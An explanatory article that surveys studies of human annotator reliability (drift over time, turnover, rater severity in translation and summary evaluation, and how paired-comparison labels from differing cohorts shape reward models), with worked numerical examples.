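Some annotators' accuracy drifts over time, even on tasks with a right answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 small images in one session. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. The researchers chose this worker and two others because their accuracy drifted, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. Each image had about 51 labels, enough for the other workers to outvote anyone who stopped paying attention.

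### Falling agreement among three students

A smaller project, reported in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. The researchers hired three students to label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language that all three spoke natively, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training batch of 65 tweets, the students labelled seven batches of 500 between March and May. The labelling software did not show them one another's answers.

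The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that is 1 when all labels match and 0 when they match only as often as they would if chosen at random from the five options. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh, which means that two students gave the same tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which is conventionally considered excellent but doesn't show the decline.

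Abdulmumin and colleagues point to the time that passed between the first and last student's labels for the same tweet as the cause. It cannot be turnover, because the same three people did all the work.

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Matching pairs of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
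| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

They suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy levels and read borderline tweets in similar ways. They also connect the longer gaps to the university calendar. Agreement fell most sharply in the fifth batch, when students had tests and assignment deadlines.

But the gaps were longer in later batches, averaging less than a day in the first two and over 20 days in the last. Many of the tweets with short gaps therefore probably date from the first weeks, when the students had recently been trained and may have been more careful. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to compare short and long gaps within the same batch, which they don't report doing.

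It is also unclear why students who judged independently should agree more when they work at the same time. If each student's standard drifts separately after the training, two students will agree less as the weeks pass, even if they label a tweet at the same time. Working at the same time would raise agreement only if something affected both students at once, such as a news story, a shared deadline or a conversation.

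The 901 tweets in the first row suggest that the students coordinated their work. If the time each person takes on a tweet varies by about ten seconds, two people who start together will typically be more than two minutes apart after 100 tweets. Three people are unlikely to stay within a minute of one another for hundreds of tweets unless they wait for each other. The students may have sat in the same room, where they could have talked even with the labels hidden on screen, but there is no direct evidence of this.

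The three students' 98% agreement on these tweets is also surprisingly high. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that Setswana political comment is often ironic or indirect, which makes the line between negative and neutral ambiguous. People often disagree even with themselves on questions of this kind. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label antitheses in research papers, partly by whether they found them annoying. When they were shown 80 items again without warning, one annotator gave the same label to 61 and the other to 67. The students' higher agreement means that either these tweets were unusually easy or the students influenced one another.

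Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend shared online sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets in real time. Such sessions would probably raise agreement, but not necessarily accuracy. Judging aloud also raised agreement in MacNeil and Sherif's dark room, although the light people were judging wasn't moving. If the students adopt one another's mistakes, the majority label will contain them too. A project could test for this by having the students label a random half of each batch at the same time in separate places, and the other half days apart. The researchers also recommend having each annotator relabel a few training items at the start of every batch, which avoids this problem and would show who has changed.

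The study's evidence of inattention is weaker than it looks. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of labelling without much thought. But labels in random order would have an average run of 1.6 with the final dataset's mix of 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and 1.8 with 5% positive, 45% negative and 50% neutral. A modest drop in positive labels could therefore explain much of the increase.

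Standards can also shift from one sitting to the next. One of the two annotators in the antithesis study labelled two batches on different days, and called 5.6% of items from 2026 papers annoying in the first and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch. The items came in random order, so the jump is unlikely to reflect a change in the papers. However, the researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began, which may have affected how the annotators labelled the second.

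### What practice changes

Annotators' work may also improve over time as they learn. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, looked for this in 25 people who labelled AI-generated dialogues about pressure on teenagers. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the other 15 were adolescents, parents and teachers. The labels were 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Everyone labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the first 30 again.

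The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average only 65% of a technique's labels remained after the second round. The table breaks down the results, with agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

| | Techniques per dialogue, first and second round | Agreement with others in the group, first and second round | Agreement with their own earlier labels |
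|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.06, 2.29 | 0.383, 0.405 | 0.514 |
| Non-experts | 2.68, 2.51 | 0.290, 0.286 | 0.394 |
| Everyone | 2.43, 2.42 | 0.319, 0.327 | 0.442 |

The total stayed steady because experts found more techniques the second time and non-experts found fewer. Annotators agreed with their own earlier labels only slightly more than with one another's. They also became faster and more confident, but neither change shows that their labels improved.

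To find out whether the labels had improved, Markiewicz and colleagues compared language models that learned from the first-round labels with models that learned from the second-round labels. They used only the techniques that at least three of a dialogue's five annotators had chosen. They scored each model by how much its answers overlapped with the annotators' labels for the main set of dialogues, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

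| Model and method | First-round labels | Second-round labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, shown 3 examples | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, shown 10 examples | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, shown 30 examples | 0.521 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the full set | 0.268 | 0.275 |

The later labels did slightly better every time. When the researchers counted every technique that two annotators had chosen, the difference was no longer significant.

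One weakness of the test is that the same 25 people also produced the labels used as correct answers. They did the first round before a session that answered their questions about the task, and labelled the main set after it. Second-round labels may therefore match the main set better only because the annotators had settled on one way of applying the definitions, whether or not it was better. Comparing both rounds with labels from outside experts would be a fairer test. Still, a developer who wants consistent training data has some reason to treat the first week's labels as practice.

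### Projects where people come and go

The students and the 25 annotators worked in fixed groups, but large projects have constant turnover. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long project in which volunteers wrote and edited example prompts and answers for training language models. It had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. Few stayed for the whole year, and users were active on an average of five days, mostly soon after joining.

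The number of contributors also differed greatly between languages. Half of the 65 languages had 15 or fewer, and in 12 languages the five most active people wrote everything. One volunteer produced all the Zulu examples. If someone else had taken over halfway through, a different person would have written every later Zulu example, while losing one of the 130 English contributors would hardly have affected the English data. Contributors can also leave all at once. Burmese began with 35 motivated volunteers, who withdrew when civil war broke out.

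Data can also change because a project's rules change, even without drift or turnover. Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced a score that rewarded quality and encouraged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers then became markedly longer. Someone who compared early and late data without knowing about the score might conclude that the newcomers were wordier. Singh and colleagues can date the change because they recorded when the score was introduced.

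Paid platforms have turnover too. In *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) published about six months of records from a commercial platform run by the Chinese company NetEase. New workers kept joining throughout that period, and 2,413 workers gave six million answers to multiple-choice questions, such as which of several pictured gestures differs most from the others.

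Workers' accuracy also varied a great deal between sets of questions. The platform releases questions in sets that usually take a day or less, and in some sets a worker's accuracy differed from their overall average by more than 50 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the workers themselves changed that much, because some sets may have been harder, and a worker who answers only a few questions in a set can do very badly by chance.

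Better evidence comes from methods that estimate how reliable each worker is and give more weight to the reliable ones. Wang and colleagues tried ten of these, and nine worked better when they estimated reliability separately for each set of questions than with one fixed value per worker. The most accurate method got 95.3% of the questions right with fixed values and 96.7% with separate ones, almost a third fewer errors. Estimating reliability separately for each type of question raised accuracy only to 95.4%, so differences in workers' skill between types explain little of the gain. Changes over time could explain the rest, but so could differences in difficulty between sets of the same type.

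Newcomers may also differ from the people who joined first. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, recruited people through Prolific to judge whether news interviewers were paraphrasing their guests. Everyone completed the same short training, which included checks of attention and understanding. For one part of the dataset, they recruited people over six days in June 2023, and those who joined later took longer and passed fewer checks.

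Wegmann and colleagues do not know why the workers recruited later did worse. The quickest and most experienced people on a platform may take new jobs first, leaving less practised workers for later. The difference probably had little effect on the published labels, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed the checks and recruited everyone at once for later rounds. A project without such checks could mistake a weaker second cohort for a decline among its original workers.

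### Which tasks stay stable

The social influence study offers the clearest comparison because the same people labelled the same dialogues in the same weeks, and only the technique differed. The annotators kept about 75% of their labels for flattery, which a reader can point to in the text, but only 41% for "liking", which depends on an impression of the whole exchange. They changed many of the other "liking" labels to "labeling", a more specific technique. Labels therefore seem more stable when annotators can point to what justifies them.

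The Setswana tweets fit this pattern, since annotators disagreed between negative and neutral 1,448 times, over three times as often as between positive and neutral. When many items lie near a vague boundary, a small change in an annotator's standard changes many labels. Most of the image descriptions that Hata and colleagues studied were far from any boundary, so the same change would have affected few of them.

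When a task has right answers, a project can use hidden questions to detect unreliable workers, and can outvote them. Individual workers can still become unreliable, as the NetEase workers and the inattentive image labeller show. Right answers also make newcomers easier to assess. Hata and colleagues used workers' accuracy on their first five question-writing tasks to predict their accuracy at the end. The predictions were off by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for predictions that assumed every worker was average. The test covered only people who completed at least 200 tasks, so it is weak evidence about those who left early.

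These studies differ in their workers as well as their tasks. Hata and colleagues had thousands of workers and looked mostly at those who stayed, while the Setswana project depended on three students with exams to sit. The number of people who judge each item may matter as much as the kind of question. Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is usually at a disadvantage in both respects, because there is often no agreed right answer and only one person judges each pair.

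## Scores for AI translations and summaries: when different raters change the ranking

A rater's severity largely cancels out when they choose between two answers, but not when they score one AI output at a time. A translation system can then rank lower because stricter raters happened to score its translations.

Researchers have closely studied how changing the raters affects rankings in machine translation, where the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks competing systems. In one common method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark every error they find as major or minor. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts most major errors as 5 points and most minor ones as 1, so a lower score is better. If two raters find the same error but only one calls it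 major, their scores for it usually differ by a factor of five.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, gave each MQM rater about the same amount of work from each system, so the raters' averages should have been similar. Every rater's average was within 20% of the overall mean for English to German, and within 30% for Chinese to English.

Differences of this size can decide a ranking. Suppose two systems are equally good, with an average score of 1.40 points, where higher scores are worse. One rater is 20% stricter than average and the other 20% more lenient, so they give 1.68 and 1.12 points for the same work. If the strict rater scores 60% of the first system's translations and 40% of the second's, and the lenient rater scores the rest, the first system looks worse by 0.11 points. In the English–German data described next, the second and fourth of 15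 systems were also 0.11 points apart.

### Would a repeat study give the same ranking?

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied how to organise human evaluations so that repeating them would give the same ranking of systems. At Google, they collected nearly 140,000 scores for short segments, mostly single sentences, from 181 documents. Seven professional translators scored German translations by 15 systems, and six scored Chinese translations by 13 systems. Both sets of systems included a human translation. For each document, three raters scored every translation.

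Two raters often ranked systems differently on a single document but agreed much more across all the documents they both rated. On a single document, they typically put about 70% of pairs of systems in the same order for German and 65% for Chinese. Across all their shared documents, they agreed on about 85% of pairs for German and over 90% for Chinese.

Riley and colleagues measure replicability by the stable ranking probability. They take many studies with the same design and compare them two at a time. A comparison succeeds if every system that was significantly better than another in the first study also scores better than that system in the second, even if the second difference is not significant. The stable ranking probability is the share of comparisons that succeed.

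The measure is strict because one reversal is enough for failure. If the first study finds 60 significant differences and the repeat has an independent 99% chance of confirming each, it confirms all 60 only 55% of the time. But the measure can also make a weak study look better than it is, because a study that finds no significant differences always succeeds, as the repeat has nothing to contradict.

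Riley and colleagues simulated repeats of a study because running a real one hundreds of times would cost too much. For each simulated study, they chose some of the documents and used scores from one of the three raters for each translation. They ran 250 such studies for most combinations of design and size. The table summarises the results.

| Choice of design | English–German | English–Chinese | Recommendation |
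|---|---|---|---|
| One rater scores all systems' translations of a document | About twice as stable as unrestricted allocation | Much more stable | Strongly in favour |
| All raters do equal amounts of work | More stable | Less stable | In favour, with training to reduce differences between raters |
| Adjust every rater's scores to the same mean and spread | Small gain in large studies, bigger in small ones | Modest gain | Weakly in favour |
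| One rating per translation instead of two on half as many documents | More stable | More stable | In favour |

Having the same rater score all the translations of a document has the clearest benefit. The rater's general tendency to give high or low scores then affects every system, and so does a dislike of a certain style in, say, news articles. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents, removes only the effect of the general tendency. This method was much better than unrestricted allocation but usually worse than keeping each document with one rater.

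Raters are not consistent from one translation to the next, so using one rater per document does not guarantee equal treatment. Song and colleagues looked at errors in wording that two translations shared. Raters who saw one translation at a time marked the same words in both 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to German. When the same raters saw the two translations side by side, the rates rose to 68% and 79%. They did the side-by-side ratings a year later, so extra practice may explain part of the increase.

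The evidence for equal workloads is mixed. Riley and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to an unusual pattern in the data, where raters disagreed about individual documents but agreed on the overall ranking, so a rater who did most of the work reached much the same ranking as anyone else would have. Part of the result may also come from how the studies were simulated. The Chinese documents were split into two groups, each with its own three raters. In the most unequal studies, one person scored nearly all of each group, so about one repeat in nine would have relied on the same two people and produced almost exactly the same scores.

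Riley and colleagues adjusted for severity by subtracting each rater's mean from that rater's scores and dividing the result by the rater's standard deviation. This stops strict raters, whose scores vary more, from having the most influence on the ranking. It helped most when the allocation was poor, and in the Chinese data it could make up for not keeping documents together. But it assumes that raters received work of similar quality. If one rater scores only the best system and another only the worst, both end up with a mean of 0 and the real difference between the systems disappears.

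### One rating per translation, or two?

A developer with a fixed budget can have raters score many documents once or half as many twice. Riley and colleagues describe this as a choice between reducing two kinds of noise. A second rating reduces the effect of one rater's errors, while more documents reduce the chance that the sample happens to favor one system.

A simple model makes the recommendation easier to understand. Suppose the budget pays for N ratings of each system, with m ratings per document, and the same raters score both systems being compared. Let d² be the variance of the true difference between the systems from one document to another, and e² the variance of the rater's error in judging that difference. If the errors are independent, the variance of the estimated difference is

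(m × d² + e²) / N

In this model, one rating per document is always at least as good as two, however noisy the raters are. With a fixed number of ratings, the raters' errors average out equally well, but rating each document twice halves the number of documents. If d² and e² are equal, two ratings per document make the typical error 22% larger. The choice matters little if the difference between the systems hardly varies from document to document.

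The independence assumption fails when raters have lasting preferences, such as a liking for literal translation. These favour the same systems on document after document. If such preferences vary between raters with variance t² and R raters share the work equally, they add

t² / R

to the variance. Neither more documents nor more ratings from the same people will reduce this term. With seven raters and a standard deviation of 0.2 points between them, it alone produces a typical error of 0.08 points, slightly more than the gap between the second and third systems in the German ranking.

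Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found that ignoring such habits makes results look more certain than they are. They simulated comparisons between AI models using comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When the simulation accounted for the same raters rating every comment in a batch, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to either 1,000 or 2,500 on seven of eight measures.

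The best number of raters per item depended on the measure, which may explain why Pandita and colleagues seem to contradict Riley and colleagues by recommending more raters per item. In the batch simulation, when the measure was accuracy against the most common answer, one rating per comment was enough at the smallest successful budget. When the measure compared the full spread of answers, the smallest successful budget used 20 ratings per comment. A single rating per item can be enough to rank average quality, but it cannot show how much people disagree about an item.

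The simulations by Riley and colleagues also do not test what happens when a new team does the rating. With equal workloads, the same seven or six people took part in every simulated study, so the pool's shared preferences were present each time. Most comparisons also used the same documents, so about a third of the scores were identical in both studies. The test of one rating against two used newly drawn documents each time, but the raters still came from the same pool. The stable ranking probability therefore shows how much a ranking depends on how work is divided within a team. Even if this probability is high, a later team could reach a different ranking.

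### When a different team scores the same translations

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of a new team. A new group of raters scored English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition, using nearly the same method as the original raters. In this method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark errors and then score the translation from 0 to 100. One new rater first scored each of 497 segments, and then two more people from the same group scored everything again.

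| System | Original raters | New raters, one score per segment | New raters, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 90.5 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| Unbabel | 89.4 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| Human translation | 89.1 | 73.0 | 72.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 88.5 | 75.5 | 74.5 |
| Yandex | 86.8 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| Online-G | 85.6 | 68.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 62.8 |

Scores fell by 16 points on average when the team changed. Adding two more raters from the new team changed each system's score by about one point at most. Repeated scoring within a team can therefore give a very steady average that another team would not reproduce.

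The ranking changed because some systems' scores fell more than others. Claude 3.5 lost 13 points and Unbabel lost 19, so Claude 3.5 rose from fourth place to second and Unbabel fell from second to fifth. Four of the 28 pairs of systems changed order.

Whether this counts as a successful repeat depends on which study's findings are checked against the other's. The original scores showed only that Llama 3 was significantly worse than the other seven systems, and the new team confirmed that. The new team also separated the eight systems into six significantly different groups. With that many groups, second and fifth place can't share one, so Claude 3.5, in second, was significantly better than Unbabel, in fifth. The original raters had put Unbabel ahead of Claude 3.5.

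Popov and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to the choice of raters. The new raters had to be native Russian speakers with advanced English, and received extra examples of major and minor errors. They spent a median of about two and a half minutes on each translation, compared with 34 seconds for the original team, and marked five times as many errors. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, which had a system in the competition, but that system rose only one place.

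The new raters also saw all eight translations at once, whereas standard ESA shows one at a time. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar change on English–Japanese translations. Average scores were 4 to 7 points higher when raters saw two to four translations together than when they saw one. If the effect is similar with eight, it cannot explain a fall of 16 points. In the same experiment, two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average, and when one rater scored it twice, the scores differed by 8 to 14 points.

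A low average can come from a careful rater as well as a harsh one. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, a follow-up by Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), professional translators reviewed errors that had already been marked, without being told who had marked them. They kept 81% to 83% of their own marks unchanged but only 62% to 67% of another person's. Even when reviewing their own work, they added 30% to 41% more errors, so raters overlook many of the errors they leave unmarked. Adjusting all raters to the same mean therefore treats someone who finds more errors as if they were only stricter.

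Another change of raters altered the ranking much more. For *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) had new online workers score German–English translations that an earlier crowd had scored for WMT in 2022. When the new workers read the translations as text, 26 of the 45 pairs of systems came out in the opposite order. The system Lan-Bridge fell from first to ninth place, and PROMT rose from tenth to third.

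Chance explains much of this, because the new study had only 349 to 475 scores per system, compared with 2,100 in the original. At that size, the difference between two systems has a standard error of about 0.07 on the adjusted scale, and nine of the ten systems lay within 0.17 of one another. Seven of the 26 reversals are harder to attribute to chance, because the difference was significant in both studies. For example, the first crowd rated Lan-Bridge significantly better than Online-W and Online-A, while the second rated both significantly better than Lan-Bridge. Three of the seven involve the human translation, which the new workers ranked last. Both studies adjusted each worker's scores to a common mean and spread, so uniformly harsher scoring cannot be the cause.

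Such an adjustment also hides any change in severity between teams. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by including the same anchor items in every rater's work. If the agreed average for these items is 3.0 and a rater's average is 3.2, 0.2 is subtracted from all that rater's other scores. This puts different teams on one scale, but it does not remove a rater's preference for particular systems.

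### Correcting the ratings of OpenAI's summaries

Some researchers discard an unusual rater's work instead of correcting it. Song and colleagues removed one of their eight Chinese–English raters, who had marked about 6,900 errors in the side-by-side task while the other seven averaged about 2,000. They dropped every segment this rater had scored, even though two other people had also scored each one, which reduced the data from 377 segments to 220. Yet this rater, like the others, marked shared errors more consistently when translations appeared side by side. Correcting for the rater's severity might have let the researchers keep some of the discarded data.

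Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, tried such a correction on 6,312 ratings collected by OpenAI. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models with different training, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

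The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model separately to the summaries from each source. The model also estimated how each rater used the seven-point scale, since some people avoid the highest and lowest scores. Most raters had severities near 0 logits, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also tended to stay near the middle of the scale. The paper plots these severities but doesn't give their range as a number.

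The correction changed the top of the ranking. By raw average, a model called T5 ranked first among the AI systems, a model trained on news summaries second, and a model trained with human feedback third. After the correction, two human-feedback models ranked first and second, ahead of T5, the news-trained model and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters scored the leading human-feedback model, so its raw average understated its quality.

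Rater severity cannot explain the whole change in ranking. When the researchers fitted a simpler statistical model with no rater terms, the leading human-feedback model had already moved from third to second.

The rest of the correction is based on limited data. Each rater scored an average of only about 22 summaries from each source, which is not much for estimating both how severe the rater is and how they use the scale. Only 371 summaries, about 20 per source, had ratings from more than one person, and these are the only direct link between raters when each source is analyzed separately.

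The corrected scores are comparable only if the raters of every source were equally severe on average, as with exam years analysed separately. The researchers tried to put all 19 sources into one model, but they could not separate the effects with the data they had. They call their results a proof of concept. A simpler check would be to compare two systems only on articles where the same person rated both.

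Correcting for rater severity does not make raters interchangeable, even when their ratings are well linked. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the many-facet Rasch model to ratings of 1,600 summaries by three experts and five crowd workers. They compared the corrected scores with those from seven language models acting as raters. The rank correlation was 0.41 with all eight people and 0.69 with only the experts. Both comparisons used the same summaries and the same language model ratings, and the correction had already removed differences in overall severity. The choice of human raters therefore greatly affected how reliable the automatic raters appeared.

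## Choosing between two answers: which rater differences cancel and which remain

A rater's severity affects every score they give, so researchers who use scores to rank AI systems try to correct for it. This correction is unnecessary when raters choose between two answers instead. In *Rank ordering and paired comparisons*, Bramley and Oates (2010) describe a severe judge who thinks two pieces of work both deserve a B and a lenient judge who thinks both deserve an A. They may still agree on which piece is better.

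### Why severity drops out

Bramley (2007), in *Paired comparison methods*, sets out the argument, which Andrich had published in 1978. A judge's impression of a script is the script's quality, minus the judge's severity, plus a chance element that varies from one reading to the next:

impression of A = quality of A − severity + chance in reading A

impression of B = quality of B − severity + chance in reading B

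The judge picks the script that makes the better impression, so only the difference between the two lines matters:

impression of A − impression of B = quality of A − quality of B + difference in chance

Severity appears in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it, and nobody has to estimate it or link the raters through anchor items. British exam boards use this method to compare one another's standards. Before they adopted it, judges had to keep their own board's standard in mind and say whether another board's scripts were above, at or below it. That earlier approach works only if the judges share an internal standard.

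Some other scoring habits cancel too. A rater who avoids the ends of a scale squeezes the scores together but doesn't change which answer scores higher. A labeller who becomes half a logit stricter between January and June will choose as before, as long as their severity stays the same during each comparison. Much of the drift that researchers have measured in exam raters is drift in severity, so it is poor evidence that preference labels drift. Changes in raters' consistency or in what they value would still affect their choices.

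People also seem to find comparison easier. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged outputs that the researchers had designed to have a known order of quality. Choices between two outputs matched that order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% when annotators used a rubric, or list of criteria. A choice typically took 1.9 minutes, while using a rubric took 4.7. But the researchers estimate that about two thirds of the choices' margin over chance was associated with length, under one assumption about length's effect. Annotators may therefore have found the better output partly by picking the longer one.

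### What the subtraction leaves behind

Bramley points out that the method works only if judges share, to some extent, the same idea of what makes a script better. A few more terms in the formula show what happens when labellers differ in other ways:

log odds of choosing A = d × [quality of A − quality of B + w × (length of A − length of B)] + s

The term w is the extra credit this labeller gives for length, though it could equally be the credit for caution, a friendly tone or any other feature that differs between the answers. The labeller's discrimination, d, is low for someone who chooses almost at random. The last term, s, is the labeller's preference for one side of the screen, positive when A is on that side and negative when it isn't.

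Suppose A is better by 1 logit and is also the longer answer.

| Labeller | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| Typical | 73% |
| Stricter by 1 logit | 73% |
| Takes off 0.5 logits for A's extra length | 62% |
| Half the usual discrimination | 62% |
| Adds 0.5 logits to the answer on the left | 82% if A is on the left, 62% if it is on the right |
| Says "about the same" unless one answer seems better by more than 0.5 logits | 62%, with 18% for B and 20% ties |

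Several very different labellers choose A 62% of the time, so the results for one pair can't show why a cohort's choices have changed. Other pairs can help, such as one in which the better answer is shorter. The labeller who dislikes length would choose that answer more often than the typical labeller, while the one with low discrimination would still choose it less often.

The best-documented difference in taste is how much people like longer responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimated how much each participant's ratings of AI responses rose with length and other features. The weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses. The spread is uncertain, because a method with fewer assumptions could not estimate it precisely, and people who habitually write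 long prompts could appear to have a lasting taste for length.

A new group may also vary more or less than the old one. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) compared two samples of people who had rated the same artworks. Personal differences were much smaller in one sample, where only 3.1% of raters had tastes opposite to the group's overall. The numbers of raters and ratings did not explain the gap. When each pair gets one label, that label depends more on who gives it in a more varied group, even if the group's average taste is the same.

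Side preferences distort results less if the software randomises the answers' positions. With a true difference of 1 logit, a labeller who adds 0.5 logits to the left-hand answer chooses the better one 72% of the time on average, compared with 73% for a labeller with no side preference. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people saw answers in random positions and chose the second almost exactly half the time. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) also found no significant bias towards either answer. These are group results, so opposite biases in different people could have cancelled out. *Same Words, Different Judgments* found a strong bias towards the more recent answer when people received the two one after the other, in both text and audio. An analyst who knows the order can add a term for it to the Bradley-Terry formula, as *DIAL* (2026) notes.

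Allowing ties brings back a personal standard, because labellers vary in how large a difference they need before they will choose. According to Bramley, some researchers warned that a wide enough middle category practically guarantees that a study will find no difference between exam boards. The later studies therefore banned ties, and some told judges to toss a coin if they couldn't decide.

Discarding ties only partly solves the problem. Suppose one answer is better by 0.5 logits. A labeller who needs a difference of 0.2 logits to choose will express a preference 91% of the time, and one who needs 1.0 will do so 56% of the time. If a developer keeps only these preferences, the first labeller supplies more of the training data. The better answer's lead also looks larger in the second labeller's preferences, at 0.73 logits compared with 0.55 in the first's.

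Random labelling errors shrink the measured difference between answers. If chance reverses 10% of labels, a 73% preference becomes 68%, and the reward model learns a difference of 0.78 logits instead of 1. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by randomly swapping labels in a public preference dataset. With 10% swapped, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved for a small model when 16% of labels were wrong, and for a larger model when 33% were wrong. A reward model trained on completely random labels tended to score longer answers higher, so careless labelling does not necessarily produce a neutral model.

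### Two cohorts and one reward model

Differences in taste can distort a reward model even when every labeller is consistent. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.2 logits. A cohort that doesn't care about length picks the long answer 45% of the time. Another cohort adds 0.5 logits for the extra length, which puts the long answer ahead by 0.3 logits, and picks it 57% of the time.

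If the first cohort gives 60% of the labels and the second gives 40%, the labels split evenly:

0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 57.4% ≈ 50%

A reward model that fits these labels gives the two answers equal scores, even though one cohort leans towards the short answer and the other towards the long one. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make its estimate of a tie more precise.

The mix of cohorts determines what the model learns.

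| Share of labels from the cohort that likes length | Labels for the long answer | Long answer's score minus short answer's |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0% | −0.20 |
| 20% | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 40% | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| 60% | 52.5% | 0.10 |
| 100% | 57.4% | 0.30 |

If the second cohort gradually replaces the first, the reward model shifts from favouring the short answer to favouring the long one, although nobody has changed their mind. This shift would barely show up in agreement between labellers, because two people from the first cohort agree on this pair 50.5% of the time, while someone from the first cohort and someone from the second agree 49.3% of the time.

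With more than two answers, a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled labels from people with different tastes ranks the answers by their Borda count, as *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives.

Suppose 60% of labels come from people who always rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% from people who always rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, so its count, the average of its two win rates, is 0.60. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.70. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although 60% of labels prefer A to B. If turnover raises the first group's share to 70%, A's count rises to 0.70 and B's falls to 0.65, so the model ranks A first.

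Real reward models follow this rule only approximately, because developers collect only a small sample of the possible comparisons and the model has to fit one scoring function to many different prompts (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026).

### How often people repeat a choice

Even when the raters stay the same, they do not always repeat their choices. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, ten people judged pairs again after three days and repeated 68% of their 75 choices. The 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 77%, assuming the choices are independent.

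"Much better" choices were repeated 74% of the time and "slightly better" ones 59%, but with so few cases, this gap could be due to chance. The researchers still built their reward model using only the 291 pairs with a "much better" choice. Discarding slight preferences may reduce noise, but it also loses information about close calls.

Choices in the study were probably easier to repeat because participants judged answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. Commercial labellers who compare two similar answers to a stranger's question might repeat their choices less often.

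A rater can have a real preference and still repeat their choice only 68% of the time. If they pick the answer they prefer 80% of the time, two independent choices will match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Each choice is then fairly informative about their preference, even though nearly a third of pairs get a different label the second time.

Two other recent studies repeated related kinds of judgment.

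| Study | What people judged | Same answer the second time |
|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which of two answers they would rather receive | 68% |
| *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* | Whether the wording of a sentence annoyed them | 76% and 84% for two annotators |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | How similar two answers were overall, in form and in meaning, from 1 to 5 | 67%, 75% and 79% |

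The percentages are not directly comparable. Choosing the same one of five ratings is harder than choosing the same side, and the two annotators of annoying wording could match often because they found most sentences acceptable. They gave the same label as each other 73.6% of the time, only slightly less often than they repeated their own. But one found 91 uses annoying and the other 66, and only 19 of these uses annoyed both. Each annotator was far more consistent about what they found annoying than the two were with each other, so their tastes partly differed. Those differences would remain if they chose between two versions of a sentence.

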